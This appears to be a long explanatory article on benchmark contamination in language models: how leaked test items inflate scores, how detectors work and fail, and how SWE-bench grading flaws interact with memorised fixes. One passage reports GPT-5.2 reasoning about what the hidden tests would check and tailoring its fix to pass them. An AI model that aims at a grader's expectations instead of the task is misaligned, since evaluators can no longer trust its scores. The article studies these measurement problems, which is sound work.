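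The difference more likely comes from the models than from the numbers in the word problems. Those numbers could act as a cue, much like Singh's keys, but the reworded MATH problems also kept their numbers, and the small models gained nothing from them. Llama 2 and Pythia 12B had already learned enough English to treat two versions of a question as similar, and they were trained on the leaked questions during fine-tuning, at the end of training. The MATH models had at most 344 million parameters, and their leaked problems were scattered through pretraining. No single experiment has varied model size, training stage and the type of leaked material separately, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

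The collapse in scores under rewording is therefore the result less likely to apply to frontier models. These models handle paraphrases easily, so they may well still give a memorised answer when the question is reworded. An equal score on a paraphrased test alone isn't good evidence that the original score was free of contamination.

### Gains on items that did not leak

The mixture formula assumes that training on leaked items raises scores only on those items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger et al.) tested this by splitting benchmarks in half, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and testing it on both. Some duplicates were exact copies. Others were "semantic duplicates", which look different from the original but share its logic, so a model that learns to solve the duplicate can also solve the test item. The paper calls contamination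 with semantic duplicates "soft".

The clearest result came from 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. A program had generated each story from a tree of facts about the suspects, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by writing a new story from the same tree. The model solved 66% of the mysteries before it was trained on semantic duplicates of half of them. Afterwards, it solved between 86% and 88% of that half and about as many of the other half. Training on exact copies had the same effect. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score, so a shared topic was not enough to raise it.

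Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned MuSR's mysteries rather than detective reasoning in general. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since the model's accuracy on the other puzzles was close to chance throughout. The training examples also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that solves about 92% of the mysteries. When a weaker model wrote the reasoning, accuracy on MuSR's mysteries rose to only about 82%. Some of the gain therefore came from imitating a good method for solving this kind of mystery, which would also help with mysteries that had not leaked.

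Other benchmarks gave less consistent results. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, exact copies raised accuracy on the leaked half from 46% to 63% but hardly helped on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning than a gain limited to MBPP. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones reduced accuracy by almost 9 points. Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, including puzzles in the half meant to be unseen.

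These experiments used concentrated doses, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a realistic one from how often semantic duplicates occur in Olmo 3's training data. For each MBPP test item, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 murder mysteries, and compared them with models trained on clean examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the mysteries that had not leaked was higher than in the clean run by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, and by 9.9 points for Qwen3 8B.

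The Olmo result is the least reliable. Halfway through, its two runs showed no difference, while both Qwen models already showed a clear gap. Part of Olmo's final gap appeared because the clean model got worse.

The dose is also less realistic than it sounds, because the rate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks, such as flattening a nested list, appear in much ordinary code. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in the data they searched. Because they leaked 125 items at once, duplicates of one benchmark made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The experiment shows that a leak of this size can raise scores on items that did not leak, but not that a typical benchmark has a leak this large.

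When such spillover happens, dropping the leaked items no longer recovers the clean score. If the leak in the opening example also raised accuracy on the other items from 60% to 70%, the score would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%, and an evaluator who dropped the leaked items would report 70% instead of the clean 60%.

Some researchers instead try to correct for contamination by interfering with the model's sampling so that it can't simply recite memorized answers. They usually judge success by whether the average score returns to that of a clean model, but Hou and colleagues show that this can mislead. One method brought the contaminated Llama 2 within about 2 points of the clean average, yet the scores on many individual questions were still too high or too low. Averaged over the whole test, the inflated scores added about 10 points and the deflated ones subtracted about 8, so the errors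 mostly cancelled out.

### What is known about stronger models

Outsiders can't retrain a company's best model without the leaked data, so they have to estimate indirectly how much the leak raised its score. One way is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K at the data company Scale AI, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The models they tested are now long out of date, but the design is still instructive.

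GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new word problems designed to match GSM8K. Human writers produced problems after seeing three GSM8K examples with a similar number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any on which the answers disagreed. It then selected problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. To check the match, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. They picked the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

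In the final version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues put the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k at 8%. The older figure of 13% still circulates because it remains in their summary on Scale AI's website. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in GSM1k in almost every size and version. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

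Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that gave higher probabilities to the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions fairly low probabilities. Another family's scores barely fell, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, which it couldn't have done by memorization alone.

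They suggest that the leading models' scores may have dropped only slightly because the developers filtered their data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

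The top models of mid-2024 scored above 95% on GSM8K. Under the mixture formula, a model that can solve 95% of a test unaided can gain at most 5 points, even if every item leaked. The small drops therefore show that these models could do grade-school arithmetic, but they don't show that the training data were clean or that scores on harder tests weren't inflated.

The controlled experiments don't settle what happens on harder tests either. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that at frontier scale, memorisation and real reasoning would interact in ways that models of 344 million parameters can't reveal. A frontier model has far more capacity to memorise, but it also trains on far more fresh text, which dilutes a leak. Singh's 31-billion-parameter model is closer in size, but he drilled it on the leaked facts immediately before the test. A leak can inflate a score more when the model's true accuracy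 is low. The leak that adds 1 point at a true accuracy of 90% would add 11 points at 40%, if the model got 95% of the leaked items right in both cases. True accuracies that low are mostly found on new and difficult benchmarks, which are the ones developers use to show progress.

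## How contamination is detected, and how detection fails

Researchers need evidence that a leak happened before they can estimate how much it inflated a score. The evidence they can look for depends on their access. With the training data, they can search for the test items. With the probabilities a model assigns to each token, they can check whether the test is suspiciously predictable. Most outsiders who study the leading commercial models have neither and can only send text to the model and read its output.

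### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has the training corpus can run the same n-gram comparison that developers use as a filter, and report the share of test items with a match. The comparison misses paraphrases and translations, and it raises false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. A search would find those passages in the training data of almost any model, even if the questions had never leaked.

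The result also depends on settings such as n-gram length. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) notes that OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3 and a study of the web dataset C4 used different lengths and cleaned the text differently, so their contamination figures are not directly comparable. Searching also takes a lot of computing power because training datasets can be very large. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a widely used code dataset of more than 90 terabytes.

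Overlap search is still the only method described here that can show which document leaked.

### Text that is too predictable

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text in its training data, so the model should have a lower loss on items it was trained on than on comparable items it wasn't. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities or outputs to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version flags any text with a low loss. It makes many mistakes, because a plain sentence full of common words has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it.

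Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few surprises, such as an unusual name, and training on the text makes them less surprising. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of tokens in that group. They set k to 20, which had worked best in a small trial. In a ten-token sentence, the score therefore depends on two tokens. If the model gave those two tokens probabilities of 1% and 4%, the score is about −3.9. If it gave them 20% and 30%, the score is about −1.4, which is stronger evidence of exposure.

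Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob, although it looks at rare tokens, still tends to flag unseen passages made up of common words. A successor, Min-K%++, adjusts for this but needs the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, which closed models don't provide. Paraphrasing weakens the signal further. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob's average AUC ranges from 0.56 to 0.62 on original passages of different lengths, and from 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrased ones.

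### Old text and new text

Even the 0.72 may overstate how well Min-K% Prob detects exposure. Shi and colleagues tested it on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which were almost certainly in the models' training data, and 394 pages created after the start of 2023, which could not have been. This makes the labels reliable, but the two groups also differ in content. The newer pages mention people, products and events that did not exist when the older ones appeared. A model trained in 2022 would assign them lower probability even if its training data had included none of the older pages.

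Braun describes a check in which Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort old texts from new ones by wording alone. The classifier had no access to any language model, so it could not have been detecting exposure, yet it got a high AUC on several widely used test sets, including the Wikipedia one. When Duan and colleagues instead compared training and held-out text from the same corpus, the usual membership inference methods did barely better than chance. By Braun's account, Duan and colleagues think this happens because language models train on most documents about once, and because near-duplicates make seen and unseen text hard to tell apart.

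Differences in style can mislead a detector, just as differences in date can. If one group of writers produced a benchmark's training questions and another produced the comparison questions, a detector can separate them by style without detecting exposure. Braun requires that a person who sees only the texts be unable to guess which group each came from.

The only exact way to get a comparable set of unseen items is to assign items at random before training, which only someone who controls the training can do. The alternatives are to commission a matching test, as Scale AI did with GSM1k, or to use a held-out part of the same corpus, though some corpora change over time. Most benchmarks have no suitable comparison set.

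### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues detect contamination without a comparison set by testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in other orders. The order is arbitrary in most benchmarks, but it is the same for everyone who downloads the file. A model trained on the file may therefore have learned which question follows which. Without that training, there is no reason for the model to assign the published order a higher probability.

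The auditor joins all the questions into one long text, computes its probability under the model, then shuffles the questions and repeats. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the published order, the p-value is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would produce this result about once in a hundred tests.

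With this formula, p can never be lower than 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles, so very strong evidence would take an enormous amount of computing. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. It cuts the benchmark into about 50 blocks, compares the published order within each block with the average of several shuffles, and runs a t-test on the differences.

To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a follow-up, detection became reliable at about 4 copies. In Schaeffer and colleagues' even smaller models, scores rose sharply only at about a hundred copies, so the test can probably detect exposure that has not yet raised a score.

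The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random. If a file is sorted by topic or its questions are numbered, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU had this problem. The test also works only if the model saw the questions in the published order. It might well miss paraphrased questions like those in Soofi S's data, and it would miss exact copies that a developer had shuffled before fine-tuning.

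When the researchers applied the test to well-known open models from 2023, they found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. But because they had run about 40 tests, a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance to about 0.001 as well. They treated the result as a reason to look further rather than as proof.

### Whether examples help or hurt

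Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, also compare each item with itself, but they change what comes before it. Their method, CoDeC, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. It first records the model's average log probability for the tokens of an item. It then puts one or more other items from the same dataset in front and records the average again. The difference is Δ(x). The contamination score is the share of items for which the examples lowered the model's confidence:

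S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so if examples lower the model's confidence on 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%.

Examples in the prompt usually help a model with an unfamiliar dataset because they show it the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these, so the examples add little and can disrupt its recall of the memorised text.

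CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. These figures are for whole datasets, which are much easier to classify than single items because the errors on individual items average out. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, in some cases because their items were so varied that the examples didn't help. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign.

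A high CoDeC score does not show that the test itself leaked. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, CoDeC also gave high scores for MMLU questions the model had never seen. A developer who trained only on a benchmark's official training questions, which the older convention allows, could get the same result as one who trained on the test. CoDeC is better suited to finding distributional contamination, where a model was trained too much on one kind of problem, than to determining whether particular questions leaked.

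### Questioning a closed model

The methods described so far all need either the training data or the token probabilities. With a closed model, auditors have traditionally supplied the beginning of a test item and checked whether the model could complete it word for word, which is roughly how OpenAI tested models for contamination on SWE-bench Verified. A long, exact match is hard to explain unless the model saw the item in training. But a model can benefit from having seen an item without being able to reproduce it, so a failed completion is only weak evidence that the item wasn't in the training data.

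Benchmark creators can make this kind of check easier by putting a canary string, a unique run of random characters, in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. Braun notes that the creators have to plan for this before they publish the benchmark. The method also fails if someone copies the questions without the string.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) adapted CoDeC's idea to models that return only text. The auditor cuts a document off partway through, has the model predict the next token, and notes whether the prediction is right. The auditor then repeats the request with excerpts from three similar documents placed before the cut-off document. The excerpts make some wrong predictions right and some right ones wrong, and the contamination score is the share of these changes that are from right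 to wrong.

Only about 10% of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the money. Lau and colleagues instead check up to 16 positions per document, choosing those where the preceding words also occur in the excerpts. This takes at most 3,200 requests for 100 documents.

On 11 open models with known training data, the method had an AUC of 0.95 for whole datasets, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for three earlier text-only methods. With a threshold calibrated on other models, it correctly flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones.

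These seen and unseen datasets mostly differed in date, so Lau and colleagues ran another experiment to rule out this confound. They took 16 datasets newer than the models' training data and fine-tuned each model on a random selection of them. The table compares AUCs for whole datasets in the two settings. The Zlib method adjusts a text's loss for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

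| Method | Datasets mostly of different dates | Randomly assigned exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| Zlib | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues | 0.952 | 0.858 |

Zlib's performance fell almost to chance, so part of its earlier success probably came from differences between the datasets. Loss and Min-K% Prob improved, but largely because the models had just trained intensively on a small amount of data. Such data is far easier to detect than a dataset that made up a small part of a huge pretraining corpus. CoDeC and the new method performed fairly well in both settings.

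A smaller test supports the same conclusion. It used GSM8K and a set of programming problems, which a text classifier could separate perfectly. The new method still gave the two datasets similar scores when a model had trained on both or neither. When the model had trained on only one, that dataset scored clearly higher.

The method worked much less well on the commercial models for which it was designed. It requires prefill, a feature that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually didn't continue the text. When no excerpts came before it, about 93% of their replies were comments in the style of a chat assistant, and the right token came up only about 1% of the time. Opus 4.5 got the highest possible contamination score on a set of mathematics problems, but this was based on three changed tokens in a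 single document. Lau and colleagues discarded the results for both models.

Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text. But the datasets that Lau and colleagues expected to be in these models' training data scored about the same as material from 2026. One likely reason is that strong models predict familiar text correctly with or without the excerpts, so the excerpts change few answers. The method may therefore get weaker as models improve. Some providers have also removed prefill from their newer models.

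### How often the verdicts are right

Developers mostly test detection methods on large collections of text and fairly simple open models. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods under conditions closer to a real audit, using benchmark-sized datasets and models trained in several stages. Across 25 models, the methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

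One of the three was CoDeC. Another, LLM Dataset Inference, computes several membership scores for each text in the suspect dataset and in a reference set that the model cannot have seen, then tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar overall. The third, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a small language model to write a reference set when no such set exists.

In the easiest task, the researchers knew exactly which parts of a corpus the models had trained on. LLM Dataset Inference was correct in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC was correct in 16, because it gave every dataset a high score, including the held-out halves. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was correct in 12. Its language model had learned from only 2,000 documents, and a classifier could easily tell the text it generated from the real text. This difference hid any sign of exposure. When the language model learned from nearly the whole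 corpus, the method was correct in 23 of 32 cases, but no benchmark is that large.

The next task used OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions but not on any questions from MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks as trained on, at every model size. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test portions of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty or style, which is the same confound as before. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 18 cases, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 13 and CoDeC in 9, all fewer than the 15 an auditor would have got right by always answering "not trained on".

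LLM Dataset Inference also failed to detect the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models tested. False alarms and missed leaks are therefore both common, and which one occurs depends on the dataset.

In July 2026, Katzy and colleagues held the Poisoned Chalice competition, which asked for ways to tell whether a code model had been trained on a particular file. Entrants had full access to the models. The organisers tried to remove the confound before testing any methods. They trained a classifier to separate seen files from unseen ones by their words alone, and kept only the files it got wrong.

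The winning entry, SERSEM, had an AUC of 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that entrants couldn't access during development. It gives extra weight to comments, long names and other traces of a human author, and uses the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. The other methods, including loss and Min-K% Prob, scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

However, the filtering may have created a new cue. If the organisers kept only the files their classifier got wrong, reversing its answers would sort the remaining files correctly. A method that learned from the labelled examples could have picked up this reversed pattern, so it isn't clear how much of SERSEM's lead comes from detecting exposure.

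Braun's study shows why detecting contamination from a model's activations calls for particular caution. He trained a simple classifier on the activations of models that had been deliberately exposed to some test sets, and corrected for differences in wording between the seen and unseen items. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. But the correction was itself an estimate, and accounting for its uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. Braun did not conclude either way whether models carry an internal signal of familiarity.

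### What a flag is worth

To remove leaked items from a benchmark, an evaluator has to decide whether each item leaked. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, a detector that catches 60% of leaked items and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will flag 60 leaked items and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Only 60 of its 105 flags, or about 57%, are correct.

In general, if e is the exposed share of the items, t the detector's hit rate and f its false alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

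et / (et + (1 − e)f)

The answer depends heavily on e, which the evaluator is usually trying to find out. If only 1% of the items had leaked, about 11% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

A hit rate of 60% is also optimistic. When Lau and colleagues scored single documents and allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the methods they compared caught between 12% and 35% of the documents in the training data. At those rates, if a tenth of the items had been exposed, between 21% and 44% of the flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would make each flag more likely to be correct but would catch fewer leaks.

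In the first example, the detector flags 105 items when 100 have leaked. The total is almost right, but an evaluator who deleted the flagged items would remove 45 clean ones and keep 40 leaked ones. It is safer to use the flags to estimate the exposed share. Subtracting the false alarm rate f from the overall flag rate and dividing by t − f gives (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 10%. This works only if the evaluator knows t and f for the model in question, and measuring them requires items the model is known to have seen and similar ones it hasn't.

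### Training that hides the traces

Most of these detectors were developed for base models, but today's leading models go through long reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that this training can hide contamination. They fine-tuned models on half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and then tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. Several could to some extent.

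The researchers next gave the contaminated models a short course of reinforcement learning on other problems. The detectors that had worked did worse, and more training weakened them further. The models still scored higher than models that had never seen the leaked questions, so they had not simply forgotten them. Reinforcement learning had made the models generally more confident, which shrank the difference in probability between seen and unseen questions. Wang and colleagues trace this to a part of the training formula that limits how far each update can move the model. When they added this limit to a simpler method that had not hidden the leak, detection became harder with that method too.

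In a second experiment, they took models that could already reason well and, as the last step of training, fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Scores rose sharply, but nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The models had become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark as well, much as training on some of MuSR's murder mysteries raised Olmo 3's accuracy on the others. The detectors were also at a disadvantage because they lacked the reasoning text used in training, which developers would not normally publish.

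Lau and colleagues found that later training did much less to hide exposure. Ordinary fine-tuning and training on human preferences left the signal intact in most of their models. But they tested for whole pretraining corpora by comparing them with unrelated datasets, which is much easier than comparing halves of the same benchmark, as Wang and colleagues did. Neither experiment used a frontier model, but reasoning training is now standard for frontier models, so Wang and colleagues' result is more worrying for anyone auditing them.

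### What a negative result can establish

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the benchmark didn't leak, or that the audit was too weak to notice. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to tell these apart when the right data exist. The auditor first runs the detector on similar items that the model has and hasn't seen. The difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items, is the detector's efficacy, d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a leak at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

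m = (2.49 / (e × d))²

items, where e is again the exposed share. Suppose d is 0.5, so that exposed items score half a standard deviation higher on average. Detecting a leak of 10% then takes about 2,500 items, nearly twice as many as GSM8K's test set has. Halving the exposed share quadruples the number.

The formula can give too small a sample size. In all nine experiments where Shihab and colleagues could check it properly, the recommended sample fell short of an 80% chance of detection. They suspect this is because the approximation behind the formula is inaccurate for small samples. They got better results by simulating the whole audit in advance.

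Detection also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small model with four copies of some SQuAD items, leaked in various forms. Exact copies left the clearest trace, paraphrases left a weaker one, and copies with scrambled word order left the weakest of the three. When only the answers leaked, the trace was indistinguishable from zero. An audit that reliably finds verbatim copies might therefore miss leaked answers.

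A negative result is informative if someone has measured the test's sensitivity. Oren and colleagues planted test sets in their own model's training data, which showed how many copies their method needed to detect one. They could then argue that the open models of 2023 had probably not seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. But the argument covers only verbatim copies in the published order, and it assumes that those models memorise about as readily as the model the researchers trained.

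For a closed model, outsiders usually have no matched set of seen and unseen items, so they can't measure the detector's efficacy or say how large a leak it would have missed. They can only estimate these using assumed values. For example, with an efficacy of 0.5 and a test of 1,319 items, the size of GSM8K, an audit would have less than an 80% chance of detecting any leak smaller than about 14% of the items. If the model's true accuracy were 40% and it got 95% of the leaked items right, a leak just under that size would add about 7.5 points to its score.

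## SWE-bench: contamination and faulty grading in one benchmark

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for AI programmers, has had both leaked answers, which raise scores, and tests that reject correct work, which lower them. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. In February 2026 it dropped Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but it dropped Pro as well five months later.

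### From a bug report to a graded task

SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users of a project report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests. For each task, the model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

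Two groups of hidden tests then check the result. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model has to pass every test in both groups.

The programmers who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix, so another correct fix may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue is about a function that ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires the function to show a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the project's programmers had settled on in a discussion the model can't see.

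To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. That eliminated 68.3%, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the material.

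### The February audit

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

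In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior that the task description did not include. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original pull request fixed all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

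The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks audited, which were only those that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Few of those can have impossible tests, since o3 usually passed them, but some may have tests that are too lax.

The evaluator METR found signs of this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, without knowing who wrote them. They would have accepted only about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes. However, some objections were about style, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would.

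If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best model at the time was only 3 points below that. But other estimates imply a higher maximum. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid. METR's maintainers also looked at fixes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a model can write a bad fix for a task that also has a bad test.

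Later scores show that 84% was not a real limit. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard that the testing company Vals AI ran until September 2026, Claude Opus 5 has 97.0% and nine other models have at least 92%. A score of 97% means 15 failures, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic, or the models may have had information about what the tests required.

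### When a model remembers the fix

OpenAI had noticed the second possibility in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company thought almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would probably check for it. OpenAI traced this information to Django's public release notes, which makes this a case of derivative contamination.

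A leak therefore distorts scores most on the tasks with the worst tests. A strong model can often solve a fair task without having seen the fix, so remembering it helps little. But if passing the tests requires using a name that isn't in the task description, a model that doesn't remember the fix will nearly always fail.

Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 sound tasks in Verified, or about 376. If one fails all 82 flawed tasks, it scores 75%. If the other remembers enough to pass half of them, it scores 83%. The 8-point gap doesn't show which is the better programmer. Adding the missing requirements to the task descriptions would remove most of the gap, even though the second model would remember just as much.

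To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. It could change its approach after each reply, and could sometimes prefill the start of the answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

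The published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the task's description and the exact fix, which is hard to explain unless it had already seen them. Claude reproduced a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the comment was in the code that the fix removed. A model could have learned it from any older copy of Astropy, and would be shown it anyway when attempting the task. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the probing does not show how much memorization raised their scores.

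*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the effect of contamination. It looked for tasks whose fixes were still in a project's public code at a model's training cutoff, and dropped those that the model had probably trained on. On Verified tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, this cut the success rates of the top ten entries by more than 20% of their original values. The drop was 40% for models from 2023 but only 5% for those from 2025. However, Verified has only 42 tasks of that length, and the remaining tasks may be harder than the ones dropped.

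Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired tasks from Verified with similar bug fixes from the same projects to account for differences in difficulty. They asked models to name the files that needed changing without showing them the code. GPT-4.1 named a correct file in three guesses for 71% of the Verified tasks and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

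### The second audit

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to contamination. The *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement lists 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Human writers added requirements to the issues to specify more of what the tests check. When OpenAI recommended Pro in February, it had probed models and found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

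The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many tests in an audit of 100 random tasks barely checked the requested feature. One project had implemented its "is not one of" operator backwards, and the benchmark had copied the matching tests, so a model that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

OpenAI's own audit followed in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) were found to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.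 The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task specified a single space where the hidden test expected two.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the top score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks labelled broken in the first review, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers labelled broken.

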